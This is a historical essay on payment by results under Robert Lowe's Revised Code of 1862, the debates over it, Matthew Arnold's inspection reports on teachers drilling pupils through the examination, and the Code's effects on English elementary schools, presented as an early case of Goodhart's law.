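# Payment by results under Robert Lowe's Revised Code of 1862, and its use as a parable of Goodhart's law

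## How the Revised Code paid schools, and why Lowe wanted it

The Revised Code of 1862 set the rules for British government grants to elementary schools for the children of the poor. Its best-known rule, payment by results, tied part of each school's grant to the number of its pupils who passed a yearly examination in reading, writing and arithmetic. People still cite it because it used those passes as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for whether children were properly taught, which is hard to measure, and because it looks like an early case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

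Robert Lowe, the minister behind the rule, answered for schools in the House of Commons as Vice-President of the Committee of Council on Education.

### The grants before 1862

England had no state schools in 1860. Religious bodies, chiefly the Church of England's National Society and the nonconformist British and Foreign School Society, ran most elementary schools, and the government first gave them grants in 1833 (Gillard 2018, *Education in the UK*). Each school's managers, a local and usually church-based body, raised subscriptions, collected the parents' weekly pence and claimed the grant. In return for the grant, they let one of Her Majesty's Inspectors visit once a year.

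By 1861 the money for running schools came in three main forms, apart from separate building grants. Lowe listed them in a speech of 13 February 1862, recorded in Hansard, the report of parliamentary debates. A capitation grant of about 5s. for each child who attended on at least 176 days cost £77,000 a year. Another £122,000 went mostly on topping up the salaries of certificated teachers, who had passed a government examination. The largest sum, £300,000, paid the wages of pupil-teachers, apprentices who started at thirteen and taught in the school for five years while the head teacher trained them. All of these grants depended on whether the inspector was satisfied with the school as a whole. A minute of 1853 had called for three-quarters of the children in each age group from seven upwards to pass an examination. Lowe admitted that many inspectors had never applied it, and said that if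 anyone was to blame it was his own office.

Total spending on education rose from £125,000 in 1848 to over £800,000 in 1861, on Gillard's figures. A royal commission under the Duke of Newcastle spent three years examining what the country got for this money, and reported in 1861. Its *Newcastle Report* concluded that no more than a quarter of the children received a good education, and called the teaching "too ambitious and too superficial". Except in the very best schools, teachers concentrated on the older pupils. Inspectors also looked mainly at the senior classes, so a child could attend for a long time and still leave unable to read, write and do sums with any understanding. The commissioners did not propose to keep children at school longer. They thought a child should go to work if a poor family needed the wages, which left most children only their early years in which to learn.

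They proposed a grant for every child who had attended school and then passed an examination in reading, writing and arithmetic. County and borough boards would pay it out of local rates, and central government would pay other grants that depended on attendance and the use of pupil-teachers. Chorley (2019) says the government rejected the local boards because it feared sectarian quarrels over the rates. Lowe gave the Commons another reason, that county gentlemen would have to raise the money without any say in how it was spent. He kept the examination and made it a condition of the central grant.

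### What the Code paid for

Lowe and his superior, Lord Granville, the Lord President of the Council, signed the final Code on 9 May 1862. It replaced separate payments to teachers and pupil-teachers with a single grant to the managers. The grant was in the old currency, which had 12 pence (d.) to the shilling (s.) and 20 shillings to the pound.

Under Article 40 of the Committee of Council on Education's *Revised Code 1862*, school managers could claim 4s. a year for each child in average attendance, and another 8s. for each child over six who had attended more than 200 times. Morning and afternoon counted separately, so a little over 100 full days was enough. An inspector examined each of these older children, and the school forfeited 2s. 8d. of the 8s. for each failure in reading, writing or arithmetic. For each child under six who had attended as often, the school received 6s. 6d. without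 an examination, provided the inspector thought the infants suitably taught.

The examination had six levels, called standards. At Standard I a child read a "narrative in monosyllables", wrote letters from dictation, and added and subtracted figures up to 10. At Standard IV a child read a short paragraph from one of the school's more advanced books and did a sum in money. At Standard VI a child read "a short ordinary paragraph in a newspaper", wrote another from dictation, and worked out something like a shopkeeper's bill.

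Managers could not present a child again at the same standard or a lower one. As worded, this rule in Article 46 applied to children who had failed as well as those who had passed, so a girl who failed arithmetic at Standard II one year had to try Standard III the next.

The Code also kept many of the older conditions. The building had to be healthy, the head teacher certificated, the registers accurate, and the girls taught plain needlework. The grant could not exceed either what the school raised in fees and subscriptions or 15s. per child in average attendance.

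A hypothetical school has 100 children in average attendance. Seventy are over six and have attended often enough to be examined. For simplicity, no infants qualify. Four children fail reading, five fail writing and fourteen fail arithmetic.

| | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 100 × 4s. | £20 0s. 0d. |
| Examination, if every child passed | 70 × 8s. | £28 0s. 0d. |
| Less failures | 23 × 2s. 8d. | £3 1s. 4d. |
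| Earned by examination | | £24 18s. 8d. |
| Total grant | | £44 18s. 8d. |

Suppose the teacher has some spare hours before the inspector comes. If the teacher spends them on the fourteen children who are weak at arithmetic, and half of them pass as a result, the school gains 18s. 8d. The school earns nothing extra if the hours go to children who would pass anyway or fail regardless, to geography, or to teaching a child who already reads passably to read well. The best return may come from bringing in a child who has attended exactly 200 times, since one more morning at school is worth up to 8s.

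### Lowe's case

Lowe would not have minded most of that. He told the Commons in February, according to Hansard, that "We want, not better schools, but to make them work harder". Seventy per cent of the children in attendance were under ten, and many left before they were eleven, so an excellent top class benefited very few of a school's pupils. Most children near the pass line were ones he thought teachers had neglected. When critics objected that teachers would give up on the dull children, he replied that attaching a payment to every child would draw attention to many whom schools currently ignored.

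Lowe also had to reconcile the inspectors' reports with the commissioners' findings. The inspectors had reported that reading was taught "excellently or well" in 90 per cent of schools, with figures nearly as high for writing and arithmetic, but the commissioners thought only a quarter of the children were well educated. Lowe argued that the inspectors had judged how well the masters taught, not how much the children learned. Inspection could never show what children had learned, he said, because an inspector heard a few of them and then wrote about the "tone" of the school. He also found the schools' alarm revealing, because if nine in ten really taught well, they stood to gain from an examination, yet their friends said it would ruin them. He knew of a town with two schools, each receiving about £240 a year, where one expected £350 under the new rules and the other £115.

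The department was also dealing with some 38,000 people and paid most of them directly, including 16,277 pupil-teachers who were sent individual post office orders. Lowe wanted to pay managers a lump sum and let them run their schools, but he could then no longer track how they spent it and could only check the results. Examining pupils would also let the state support cheaper teachers in places the grants had never reached (in Cornwall only one of 71 small parishes had an aided school), because the examination would show whether the teachers were doing their job. The strongest part of his argument seems to be that managers would gain freedom in how they ran their schools in exchange for a test of the results. Without some such test, that freedom would have been hard to defend to taxpayers.

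In his most famous remark, Lowe said he could not promise that the system would be economical or that it would be efficient, but it would be one or the other: "if it is not efficient it shall be cheap". Spending did fall for a few years, to around £600,000 in the mid-1860s by Gillard's account.

Lowe called reading, writing and arithmetic a minimum, not the whole of education. Schools could teach as much else as they liked, and "the only question is, how much of that knowledge we ought to pay for". His idea of the minimum partly reflected his view of the pupils, whom he did not mean to raise "above their station and business in life". He also knew that the three paid subjects would take time from other lessons. When the National Society feared that religious teaching would lose that time, he answered that schools could take it from geography and history. So he had foreseen and accepted at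 least some of the narrowing of lessons that critics later held against the Code.

Lowe also considered how schools might cheat. If the grant depended on the examination alone, managers might enrol children the day before it, so he required attendance too. If managers could choose the level at which each child was examined, children would "subside into the lower classes", where passing was easy, and a boy of eleven about to leave school might earn the grant by reading words of one syllable. Lowe therefore wanted inspectors to examine children in groups fixed by age.

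### The fight over the first draft

The scheme Lowe defended in February went much further than the one he signed in May. The government had published it the previous summer, just as Parliament rose, and the first member to reply to his speech complained that ministers had tried to replace the whole school system while the House was away. Under this draft, a school earned a penny for each attendance a child made after the first hundred and lost a third of what that child had earned for each subject failed, so the whole grant depended on the examination. The original version had included infants, but by February Lowe had conceded that examining children under six was a mistake.

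Lowe explained why he had rejected what he called "an exceedingly obvious expedient", paying half the grant on the inspector's report and half on the examination. He argued that every school would be sure of the first half. The top class would bring in some of the second half with no extra effort, and it would be cheaper to stop there than to teach everyone else. He read out a letter from an indignant opponent of the Code who had asked an inspector to try the new examination on a school. In the highest class, nobody could read or write to the level required, and three could do the sums. The manager expected a grant of £5, yet the inspector thought the school was in a fair state of efficiency. The House laughed, but the letter is strong evidence that a school could satisfy an inspector without its pupils learning much.

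Spencer Walpole, the member for Cambridge University, led the opposition with eleven resolutions, which Hansard prints with his speech of March 1862. He accepted that Parliament should test results before paying for them, but disagreed with the government about which results to test. The same commission that Lowe relied on had judged the schools' moral influence to be greater than their intellectual influence. Relying on the inspectors, it had also found discipline at least fair in 94.3 per cent of the schools with annual grants. "Do not test the least important, unless you test the most important also," Walpole told the government. He had also read a memorial from a Wesleyan minister, the Rev. Mr. Scott, who predicted that managers and teachers would concentrate on attainments "allowed a money value" and treat the rest as secondary. Scott's prediction was essentially Goodhart's law, and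 he made it before any inspector had examined a child for the new grant.

Walpole doubted that a single examination would measure even the three subjects fairly. One inspector had visited a parish that month in the rain and found a quarter of the usual children missing. Two days earlier, with snow on the ground, three-quarters would have been missing. Children also changed schools. Sir James Kay-Shuttleworth, a leading promoter of schools for the poor, had pointed out that in the districts the commission sampled, 42 per cent of pupils had been at their school for less than a year, so a pass or a failure often reflected the last school more than the present one.

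Walpole's sharpest question was why Lowe had not examined the schools child by child before drawing up his scheme, since Lowe had said he would settle the dispute between inspectors and commissioners that way. Lowe had already answered in February that merely instructing inspectors to examine more carefully would achieve nothing, because "we must enlist hope and fear to work for us". Lowe could have learned how much the children knew from an examination with no money attached. But he also wanted the examination to change what their teachers did, and a test that teachers have strong reasons to prepare for is a less reliable guide to what children would otherwise know.

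On 28 March Lowe gave way. According to Hansard, he agreed to base a "substantial portion" of the grant on the inspector's general report, drop the grouping by age, protect the wages of pupil-teachers already in post, and put future changes to the Code before Parliament. In the Lords, Granville gave the figures of 4s. and 8s. and the six standards. He said, in Hansard's *Revised Code with Changes Presented*, that he did not think the changes were improvements, since they would "weaken the stimulus". Walpole accepted the settlement on 5 May. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, he would have preferred 5s. and 10s., or 6s. and 9s., but thought it churlish to go on fighting.

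By Lowe's own reasoning, the compromise was flawed. In the example above, the school would still get £20 out of a possible £48 if every child failed everything, so long as the inspector did not object to the state of the school. Managers could also now choose the standard at which a child was first examined, which grouping by age had been meant to prevent. Article 46 limited this problem by requiring children to move up a standard at each later examination, though they could still start too low.

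### The instructions to inspectors

In September 1862 the Committee of Council on Education sent inspectors instructions signed by its secretary, R. R. W. Lingen. Inspectors were to keep judging each school's religious, moral and intellectual merits by the standard they had always used, and the examination was added to that judgment. Lingen explained that the Code did not promise a grant if the children passed, but that "unless thus much is done, no grant shall be paid". He conceded that examining individual children "must always be, to a considerable extent, mechanical", and gave this as one reason for continuing to insist on trained teachers.

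The pass mark was modest. Inspectors were to pass work they considered "fair", which meant reading that was intelligible even if not quite good, dictation with the common words spelt correctly, and arithmetic with the right method and at least one correct sum.

Inspectors could cut a school's total grant by between one-tenth and one-half if it met the examination requirements but neglected everything else. In gross cases, the school could lose the entire grant. The listed faults included neglecting subjects in certain classes, "dull and unintelligent" teaching, and "packing the school for examination", by which Lingen meant presenting children at standards that did not fairly correspond to the school's ordinary classes. He suggested that inspectors catch packing by calling for the class registers and reading out the names of two classes chosen at random.

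These were serious penalties. A one-tenth cut would cost the school in the example about £4 10s., as much as 34 failures in single subjects. But Lingen told inspectors to use the power only in serious cases, and they could not recommend a cut smaller than a tenth. Lowe had called the new penalty light, and it was, compared with losing the entire grant. But he had also argued in February that officials shrink from heavy punishments, and that small forfeits, child by child, would work because the inspector would not see the total until he added it up. An inspector who cut a school's grant for dull teaching would know the size of the penalty beforehand. He would also have little time to judge the teaching. Lingen passed on an estimate that examining and marking 150 children would take four to six hours, or about two minutes a child, and the inspector had to judge the rest of the school's work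 on the same visit.

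## Arnold's case: how schools could pass without teaching

Matthew Arnold, the poet and critic, was one of the inspectors who had to carry out Lingen's instructions. He joined the inspectorate on 14 April 1851 and resigned on 30 April 1886, according to the introduction to *Reports on Elementary Schools 1852-1882*, which collects his yearly reports to the department. He took the job to afford to marry. He never came to like the routine, according to Horovitz (1968) in *Matthew Arnold and Elementary Education*, though he told his wife within months that the schools' effects on the children were "so immense" that he expected to become interested in them. When he started, only about twenty inspectors covered some four thousand schools, according to Derek Gillard's notes to the online text of the reports. Until 1870 he visited Wesleyan, British and other schools outside the Church of England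 and the Roman Catholic Church. He also toured schools on the Continent for two royal commissions, in 1859 and 1865, and he tended to judge English schools against Prussian ones.

### The essay of 1862

Arnold opposed the Code before it came into force. His anonymous essay "The Twice-Revised Code" appeared in *Fraser's Magazine* in March 1862, while Parliament was still debating Lowe's February draft, and his allies sent a copy to every member of both Houses. Its authorship was easy to guess. Kay-Shuttleworth had already attacked the scheme in a technical letter of more than eighty pages. Arnold told his mother that he wanted to present the subject "in its essence", without the details that frightened off outsiders.

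Arnold complained mainly that the examination would encourage automatic performance at the expense of intelligence, that it would damage the teaching profession, and that Lowe had designed it as a political economist, with little interest in what an education was for. He thought the state owed poor children "general intellectual cultivation", which he called a debt and a duty. He compared an inspector under the Code to a general whose only duty is to inspect his men's cartridge boxes, even if the camp is badly drained, fever is on the way and discipline has collapsed.

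Walpole made much the same objection in the Commons that month, arguing that the government proposed to test the wrong things, or too few of them. Lowe had an answer, since he had only ever claimed to be paying for a minimum. The examinations could at least show whether pupils had reached that minimum, just as a general who inspects cartouch-boxes learns whether his men have cartridges. Arnold's later reports are more damaging to Lowe because they deny that the examinations showed even this.

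Horovitz counts the settlement of May 1862 as at least a partial victory for Arnold, because a third of the grant no longer depended on the examination.

### The old visit and the new one

The new examinations began in the second half of 1863. Arnold conducted every one in his district himself that year because he wanted to see how they worked. His report for 1863 is mild. He wrote that the new system gave schools a different kind of care from the old one, without calling it worse, and that managers might have to find another way to supply what the schools had lost.

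Under the old system, as Arnold described it, the inspector took a school class by class. He picked some children at random to read, then questioned the whole class freely on whatever they had been studying. In the upper classes of a good school, the subjects included grammar, geography and history, and his report had a separate entry for each. He learned how well the teacher handled the class and whether the children belonged in it, and he could advise the head teacher afterwards.

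The new examination grouped children by standard rather than by class. Arnold granted that it was more complete in one respect, because the inspector heard every child read. But the inspector no longer asked questions, and his forms no longer had entries for grammar, geography and history. A boy who had mastered decimals and knew some geometry had only to read a paragraph, write a paragraph and do a couple of easy sums. Arnold imagined Frederick Temple, a former inspector who had become headmaster of Rugby, examining his fifth form by having each boy conjugate one Latin verb and decline two nouns.

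Lingen's instructions required inspectors to keep the old inspection alongside the new examination, but Arnold thought this would fail even with a conscientious inspector. He argued that the old inspection had worked because teacher and pupils wanted to show the inspector their best work and hear his opinion of it. Now they were thinking about the examination, which would bring the school money or cost it money, and on the day they had "not minds for anything else". Even if the inspector asked the old questions first, in the old way, he would learn less because the children would no longer care as much about their answers. The grant therefore weakened the old inspection as a measure by drawing attention away from it, even though the department had attached hardly any money to that inspection.

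The examination was also laborious. An inspector with 200 children had to enter 600 marks in a closely ruled schedule, against the names of children he could not tell apart, in schoolrooms that were often dark. Some children would not speak, and the teacher looked at him imploringly when a doubtful child faltered. At the pace Lingen had estimated, 200 children would take between five and eight hours, and the inspector still had to go through the log-book and the accounts. Arnold found the examination less demanding than inspection in that it required no inventiveness, but it left him too tired for work that did.

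Arnold also worried that schools lost money when a child of seven was too shy to speak in front of a stranger. He thought a school might fairly be blamed for such shyness in a boy of eleven, but not in a child that young.

Arnold's account of the old inspection is open to the Newcastle commissioners' charge that inspectors looked mainly at the senior classes. He wrote that the intellectual life of a school *is* the intellectual life of its higher classes. He knew that the Code aimed to help the lower and middle parts of a school and said he did not dispute the importance of this aim. But Lowe could reasonably have read the 1863 report as a lament for the top class.

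But Lowe overlooked that random selection kept teachers from safely ignoring any child, since any of them might have to read. Arnold calculated that by 1867 about 14 per cent of the children in average attendance in his schools were too young for the examination and 27 per cent had not attended often enough. That left some 58 per cent to be examined, and the whole visit increasingly focused on them.

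### How a school passed

Arnold was angrier in his report for 1867. He had just come back from his second tour of the Continent and found English schools duller than he remembered. He wrote that teaching had taken a "mechanical turn" because most of the grant depended on a mechanical examination. Teachers were getting better at preparing children for it, and he predicted that "in the game of mechanical contrivances the teachers will in the end beat us." He said it was already possible to get children through the examination in reading, writing and arithmetic without them really knowing how to read, write or do sums.

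Arnold explained in his report for 1869 how schools could pass without teaching. Reading was the simplest subject to pass this way. The school chose a book for each standard at the beginning of the year, and the children read it "over and over again, and no other". When the inspector came, they could read their sentence or two fluently, but could not do the same with any other book. In *Payment by Results (1862-1897)*, Rapple (1991) found from other inspectors' annual reports that they met the same practice. Some tried to catch it by asking children to read backwards.

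The dictation test used the same book as the reading test. Arnold's example was Standard III, the middle of the school, where he thought careful teaching mattered most. Some books written for that standard were padded out with verse, spelling lists, dictation exercises and sums, and contained fewer than fifty pages of prose in good-sized print. The child had been reading those pages all year. The inspector had him read from one of those pages, then slowly dictated a sentence from the same lesson, a few words at a time. If the child spelt it tolerably, he passed, and the department recorded that he could write from dictation.

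In 1863 Arnold had praised the Code for improving these reading books. Compilers had stopped making small boys read sentences like "the crocodile is viviparous" and had begun to print things a child might want to read. But by 1867 supplying books designed for the examination had become a lucrative business, often run by people he thought quite incompetent.

Arithmetic was harder to fake. According to Arnold, a child had to get two sums out of three right, although Lingen's instructions had asked for only one. Teachers taught the child the rule for that type of sum and had the child practise it all year, without ever introducing the principles behind it. Arnold quoted a fellow inspector, Mr. Alderson, who expected "Government arithmetic" to become known as a special branch of the science, found only in inspected schools and notable for its "meagreness and sterility".

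This was proxy gaming, which means raising the score on a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. No teacher had broken a rule, and the children did read the sentence, spell the words and work the sums. But the year's reading had shrunk to a single short book, so Arnold thought the children had lost something for a result that was itself "an illusion".

Schools in his district entered about 13,000 children for the examination that year. Six per cent of them failed in reading, 7.7 per cent in writing and 20 per cent in arithmetic. Arnold wrote that this order fairly represented how hard each subject was to teach by rote, with reading the easiest to fake.

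The figures fit his explanation, but they would also fit others. Arithmetic may have been the hardest of the three subjects. It was certainly the easiest to mark strictly, since a sum is right or wrong, whereas Lingen had told inspectors to pass reading that was merely intelligible. Arnold also predicted that failures in arithmetic would gradually fall as teachers learned how to get children through the examination. In 1871 they were five times as common as failures in reading, a wider gap than before, but a new Code had made the standards harder by then, so the two years are not really comparable. Sir Francis Sandford, who edited the reports in 1889, left out most of Arnold's yearly statistics because he thought nobody could draw important conclusions from a few schools under changing conditions. Arnold's description of the methods is much better evidence than his percentages. He had watched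 children read well from one book and badly from others, which is hard to explain if the examination measured whether they could read.

### The book in the inspector's pocket

Arnold imagined an inspector who took a book out of his own pocket and refused the grant for every child who could not read fluently from it. This would be an easy way to distinguish children who could read from those who had only memorized a book. Engineers similarly test a trained model on examples kept out of its training.

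The managers would have refused to accept the result, and the Code's wording supported them, since it required the child to read "a paragraph from a reading book used in the school". Arnold asked whether the department would support an inspector who added a test of his own, and plainly thought it would not. The wording clearly took the examination outside the school's own books only at Standard VI, where the child read from a newspaper, and only about 4 per cent of the children he examined in 1869 were at that level.

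The wording was deliberate. In a speech quoted by Rapple, Lowe had promised the Commons "a definite, clear, and precise test", so that the public would know exactly what it was getting for its money. Managers needed precision too, because they had to pay teachers out of a grant that they would not receive until after the examination. But a school that knows exactly what will earn the money can prepare exactly that. Arnold observed that the more closely the department specified its requirements, the more managers and teachers felt entitled to hold it to the letter of them. The department had written something like a contract, so it had little reason to complain when schools met the terms.

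Defenders of the Code replied that inspectors already had the power to stop mechanical teaching. No school could draw its full grant for mechanical results unless an inspector recommended it, so if schools kept producing such results after a warning, the inspector must be carrying out only half of his instructions. Arnold answered with the book in the pocket, and then with the instructions themselves, which told inspectors not to use their power of deduction "in any but serious cases". Mechanical teaching was so widespread that an inspector who deducted often enough to stop it would soon be in conflict with the department. It also seemed harsh to fine a school that had produced the minimum the Code prescribed, and Arnold thought this a weakness of any system that sets an exact minimum and punishes those who fall short of it.

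A harder objection to Arnold's case was that every examination narrows what people study. Universities tell degree candidates what to learn, and nobody calls that a fraud. Arnold agreed that anyone who awards a certificate must say what it is for, but he thought this was a reason to use such tests sparingly. He also thought schools were in a different position from a man who wants a diploma, because they looked to the inspector for guidance on how to teach, and the department was letting a certificate examination govern his whole visit. Lowe would not have accepted this argument. Their disagreement about the examination was partly about the role of inspectors, and Lowe wanted them to check what the state had bought.

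### Paying for geography and history

By 1867 the department had noticed that schools were neglecting everything except reading, writing and arithmetic. To correct this, a Minute of 20 February 1867 offered a supplement on each pass in those subjects, up to £8 for each school department. To qualify, a school had to have enough teachers and get a fifth of its passes in the three upper standards. Its timetable also had to include at least one further subject, such as geography or history, and at least a fifth of its scholars over six had to pass an examination in it.

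Many schools in Arnold's district declined the grant as too small for the trouble. Elsewhere, according to Rapple, many teachers who had said they had no time for such subjects began to teach one, usually geography or grammar, once doing so brought in money.

Arnold predicted in 1867 that teachers would soon learn to get children through the new examination as they had through the old one. Two years later he reported that they had. The examination led the teacher to think about meeting its requirements, "not about teaching his subject", so he limited the subject as much as he could and crammed his pupils with details inside those limits. Children who had never heard of Paris or Edinburgh could recite the length, breadth and square mileage of England. One class had prepared English history from Caesar's landing to the Norman Conquest and knew a good deal about the Roman invasion of Anglesey,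 but could not tell Arnold which Prince of Wales was born at Carnarvon, on the coast opposite. Another class knew the period from Caesar to King Egbert in minute detail, but only one pupil had heard of Waterloo.

These stories come from free questioning of the kind that the main examination had pushed aside, but they are less conclusive than the example of the reading book. A class that had studied history only as far as Egbert had no reason to know about Waterloo. By Arnold's own account, most schools had let history and geography lapse before the Minute, so without it the children might have learned neither. Inspectors also failed candidates for the extra grants much more readily than candidates for the main one. Arnold thought this was because the sums were small, about £13,000 a year for the whole of England by his reckoning, so managers hardly cared whether they won the money and did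 not fight for it. If he was right, inspectors could be strict only when little money was at stake.

### A smaller examination

Arnold thought the examination a useful stimulus but objected to its "overwhelming preponderance". In 1869 he wrote that nobody questioned the advantage of examining children individually for a grant, or that the Newcastle commissioners had done well to suggest it. In 1871, when a new Code removed most infants from the examination, he asked infant schools to keep a small class for it because they would find it of use. Yet in 1881 he still wrote, in a letter that Horovitz quotes, that payment by results had been "a remedy worse than the disease".

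He therefore proposed to divide the money differently. Schools would keep the 4s. for attendance, but the examination grant would fall from 8s. to 6s., at 2s. a subject. A new grant of 3s. for each child in average attendance would go to schools where the inspector found that the teaching was intelligent, the range of teaching was proper and the work was "in good form and style". The inspector could recommend deducting a third of this grant for each criterion the school did not meet, and a school without enough pupil-teachers would get none of it.

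The sums below are for the hypothetical school in the earlier example, which had 100 children in attendance, 70 examined and 23 failures in single subjects.

| | Revised Code | Arnold's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | £20 0s. 0d. | £20 0s. 0d. |
| Examination, after failures | £24 18s. 8d. | £18 14s. 0d. |
| Intelligent teaching | none | up to £15 0s. 0d. |
| Total | £44 18s. 8d. | up to £53 14s. 0d. |

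Getting seven more children through arithmetic would now earn the school 14s., down from 18s. 8d. If the inspector found the teaching unintelligent, the school would lose £5, as much as for fifty failures. Inspectors could already deduct a similar amount under the Code, where the smallest deduction for this school was about £4 10s. But that deduction was a punishment for serious cases, whereas a school would have to earn Arnold's 3s. every year, and withholding part of it would be an ordinary part of the inspector's job.

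This would probably have made drilling less attractive, but a school could still have drilled for the 6s. and hoped to get the 3s. as well. Lowe had already objected to a half-and-half grant, arguing that every school would be sure of the inspector's half. Arnold answered that "some confidence must be reposed in the inspector" if inspection was to have any life. That is true, but Lowe had created the examination because he had lost that confidence in inspectors.

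Rapple found that some teachers fitted their teaching to their usual inspector's habits and panicked when a different one arrived. When the government introduced a merit grant in 1882, which paid more for better work, critics soon complained that inspectors awarded it very unevenly. So Arnold's plan would have moved much of the problem to the inspector's judgment, where the likely faults were leniency and inconsistency. I think he was still right to prefer that judgment for part of the grant, since it is harder to prepare pupils for an inspector who can ask anything than for fifty pages of prose.

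Arnold suggested one check on the inspectors. Schools' written work from the upper standards already went to the department, so officials there could judge whether its form and style deserved the grant. Yet in 1863, after marking nearly a thousand papers by students and trainee teachers, he had written that the English papers were far neater than the Scottish ones, but that the Scots had more culture.

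## What the scheme did to schools: the evidence and the dispute

Arnold had shown how a school could drill children through the examination. He also argued that the schools in his district were getting worse, citing their failure rates. The totals below are averages of the results in reading, writing and arithmetic. Children in the three lower standards worked on slates, and those in the upper three worked on paper.

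| School year | All standards | Standards I–III | Standards IV–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–66 | 11.9% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| 1866–67 | 13% | 11.2% | 18% |
| 1867–68 | 14.56% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| 1868–69 | 11.3% | 9.5% | 16% |

In 1867 Arnold took the rise in the failure rate to 13 per cent as a sign that mechanical teaching was weakening even the subjects the Code was supposed to strengthen. Two years later the rate had dropped to the lowest of the four, but he did not call this a recovery, because he thought many of the passes were an illusion produced by drill. It is hard to think of a failure rate he would have accepted as evidence against his view.

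Arnold could still have been right, because a pass rate can rise while teaching gets worse. Suppose 70 children in 100 can read, and half of the other 30 pass by memorizing the book, so that 85 pass. If the teaching gets worse until only 60 can read, but the drilling improves until three-quarters of the other 40 pass from memory, 90 will pass. The pass rate would also rise to 90 if the teacher taught more children to read. The figures were therefore no better evidence for Lowe's supporters than for Arnold.

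Both the rise and the fall may also have had causes that had little to do with teaching. A child could not repeat a standard, even after failing it. Rapple's *Payment by Results* (1994) quotes an inspector, Mr. Kennedy, who objected in 1867 that a child who started too high would face "an ever rising standard" every year and never be properly grounded. As more children reached their third or fourth examination, failures would have mounted in the upper standards, where Arnold's figures rose most. In 1868–69, when failures fell, his schools presented about 3 per cent fewer children. If the missing children would have failed everything, their absence would explain most of the fall. Arnold gave no sign that they would have, but a school could gain by keeping a weak child out of the examination, since he could then try the same standard a year later.

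A better test would have been to ask a random sample of all the children, including irregular attenders, to read from a book they had never seen, and to repeat this every few years, starting before 1862.

### The inspectors disagree

Without such a test, the inspectors had to rely on their impressions. Mr. Bowstead reported that the Code had made little or no difference to his best schools, had harmed the great majority, which were neither very good nor very bad, and had improved the worst. Arnold agreed about the middling schools, and largely about the best, where fairly educated parents kept the standard up. But he doubted that the worst had improved. He thought children there failed because they stayed away for months at a time, however carefully the teacher had taught them.

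Other inspectors saw gains in weak schools. Kennedy wrote that managers would no longer tolerate a master whose pupils could not earn an average grant, though he wondered whether the same good could have been done another way. Several inspectors in Rapple's survey noticed teachers helping young and slow children they had previously ignored. In an 1876 book on school inspection, D. R. Fearon thought the Code had done "good service" by forcing poor rural schools to give up showier subjects for the essentials, which was more or less what Lowe had promised.

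Mr. Duport, another of Arnold's colleagues, argued that children who were not well taught in the lower classes would never be taught at all. Arnold agreed that grounding mattered but did not think drilling from a single book provided it. He also admitted that it was hard to tell whether schools had improved since 1862. He thought an inspector could say so with confidence only if he had known the same district well for at least five or six years before the Code as well as after it, and that some of the most confident had known only one school. Arnold had been inspecting since 1851, so he met this condition better than most, but his early opposition to the scheme and his admiration for Continental schools may have biased his judgement.

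Some of the disagreement was about what to value. Bowstead was willing to believe that reading, writing and arithmetic had improved on the whole, but he thought the loss of other subjects outweighed the gain. Lowe could have accepted both observations and drawn the opposite conclusion, because he had only undertaken to pay for the minimum.

### Less money and fewer pupil-teachers

Arnold blamed the dullness he found in schools in 1867 on "the school legislation of 1862". By his own account, that legislation had introduced payment by results, cut spending and ended the teachers' position as salaried public servants. Any of these changes could have made a school duller.

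By Rapple's figures, the government grant fell every year, from £813,441 in 1861 to £636,806 in 1865, a drop of more than a fifth, while average attendance rose. Failed examinations probably account for only a small part of the drop. The hypothetical school in the earlier examples has a failure rate of 11 per cent, close to that in Arnold's district, and loses only about 6 per cent of its possible grant through failures. Most of the national saving must have come from the new rates of payment, the attendance rule and the end of separate grants for teachers and pupil-teachers.

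The average pay of a certificated teacher fell from £96 in 1861 to £87 in 1866, though it recovered by the end of the decade. Managers often paid a small fixed salary plus all or part of the grant, so teachers now bore the risk of a bad year. An inspector named Robinson described a pupil's absence on examination day as taking "so much bread" from the mouths of the teacher's family.

Arnold worried most about the pupil-teachers, whom he had once called the sinews of English public instruction. There was one for every 36 scholars in 1861 and one for every 54 in 1866. Candidates for the training colleges fell from 2,513 in 1862 to 1,478 at the end of 1866, although the number of schools that depended on such recruits had grown by about a third. The government had stopped paying head teachers to train pupil-teachers, whose weekly instruction fell from seven and a half hours to five. An agreement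 that either side could end had replaced the five-year indenture. Arnold found the remaining pupil-teachers less interested in the work and less able. A government could have made these changes without examining children, and they would probably still have harmed the schools.

Irregular attendance also did harm. In 1869 nearly half the children Arnold's schools presented for examination had been at school for less than a year. He thought the government had punished managers and teachers because this was far easier than getting children to attend and stay. Irregular attendance is a good reason not to blame teachers for every failure, but it was an old problem, so it does not explain why schools would have become worse after 1862.

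Some of what the inspectors saw is hard to explain by cuts or poor attendance. An overworked teacher might teach reading badly, but that would not explain why children could read one book fluently and struggle with the next. A smaller grant would not, by itself, lead anyone to bring sick children to school on the day of the inspection. During a scarlatina (scarlet fever) epidemic in 1865, an inspector named Warburton examined children with bandaged throats and peeling skin. When he thought he had finished, a manager asked him to examine five more, who were waiting in another room because it was unsafe to let them into the schoolroom. He later found the mother of one of them crying outside the door.

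It is less clear why schools neglected geography and history. They had less reason to teach these subjects once the subjects earned no grant, but they also had fewer pupil-teachers to help. Bowstead acknowledged that many schools now lacked the staff to teach a broad range of subjects. Teachers did return to such subjects when the government began paying for them in 1867, which suggests that money mattered. But only schools with enough teachers could claim the new grant, so this return does not clearly separate the effect of payment from that of staffing.

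### What the Cross Commission heard

The Cross Commission, formally the Commissioners Appointed to Inquire into the Elementary Education Acts, published its *Final Report of the Commissioners* in 1888, when the scheme had been running for a quarter of a century. It had questioned teachers, managers and inspectors, and sent out questionnaires.

Hardly more than two or three of the teachers who testified to the commissioners approved of the system without reservation. Teachers said that intelligent teaching did not "pay", and that managers filling a vacancy first asked what percentage of a candidate's pupils had passed. Critics had complained before 1862 that teachers neglected dull children, but the complaint now was that they neglected bright ones. One witness estimated that 20 to 25 per cent of pupils could have moved up two standards a year but had to "mark time". A child who moved up that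 quickly would run out of standards, and stop earning grants, before he left school.

Teachers, who had an obvious interest in a guaranteed income, condemned the system, but many managers condemned it almost as strongly. Mark Wilks, a member of the London School Board, listed tricks that teachers had confided to him. They passed an inspector's questions on to schools he had not yet visited, kept slow children in over the dinner hour, and used the time for religious lessons to revise the paid subjects. Some quietly allowed a backward child to be moved to another school just before the examination. Wilks did not blame the teachers much, since managers judged them by how many of their pupils passed.

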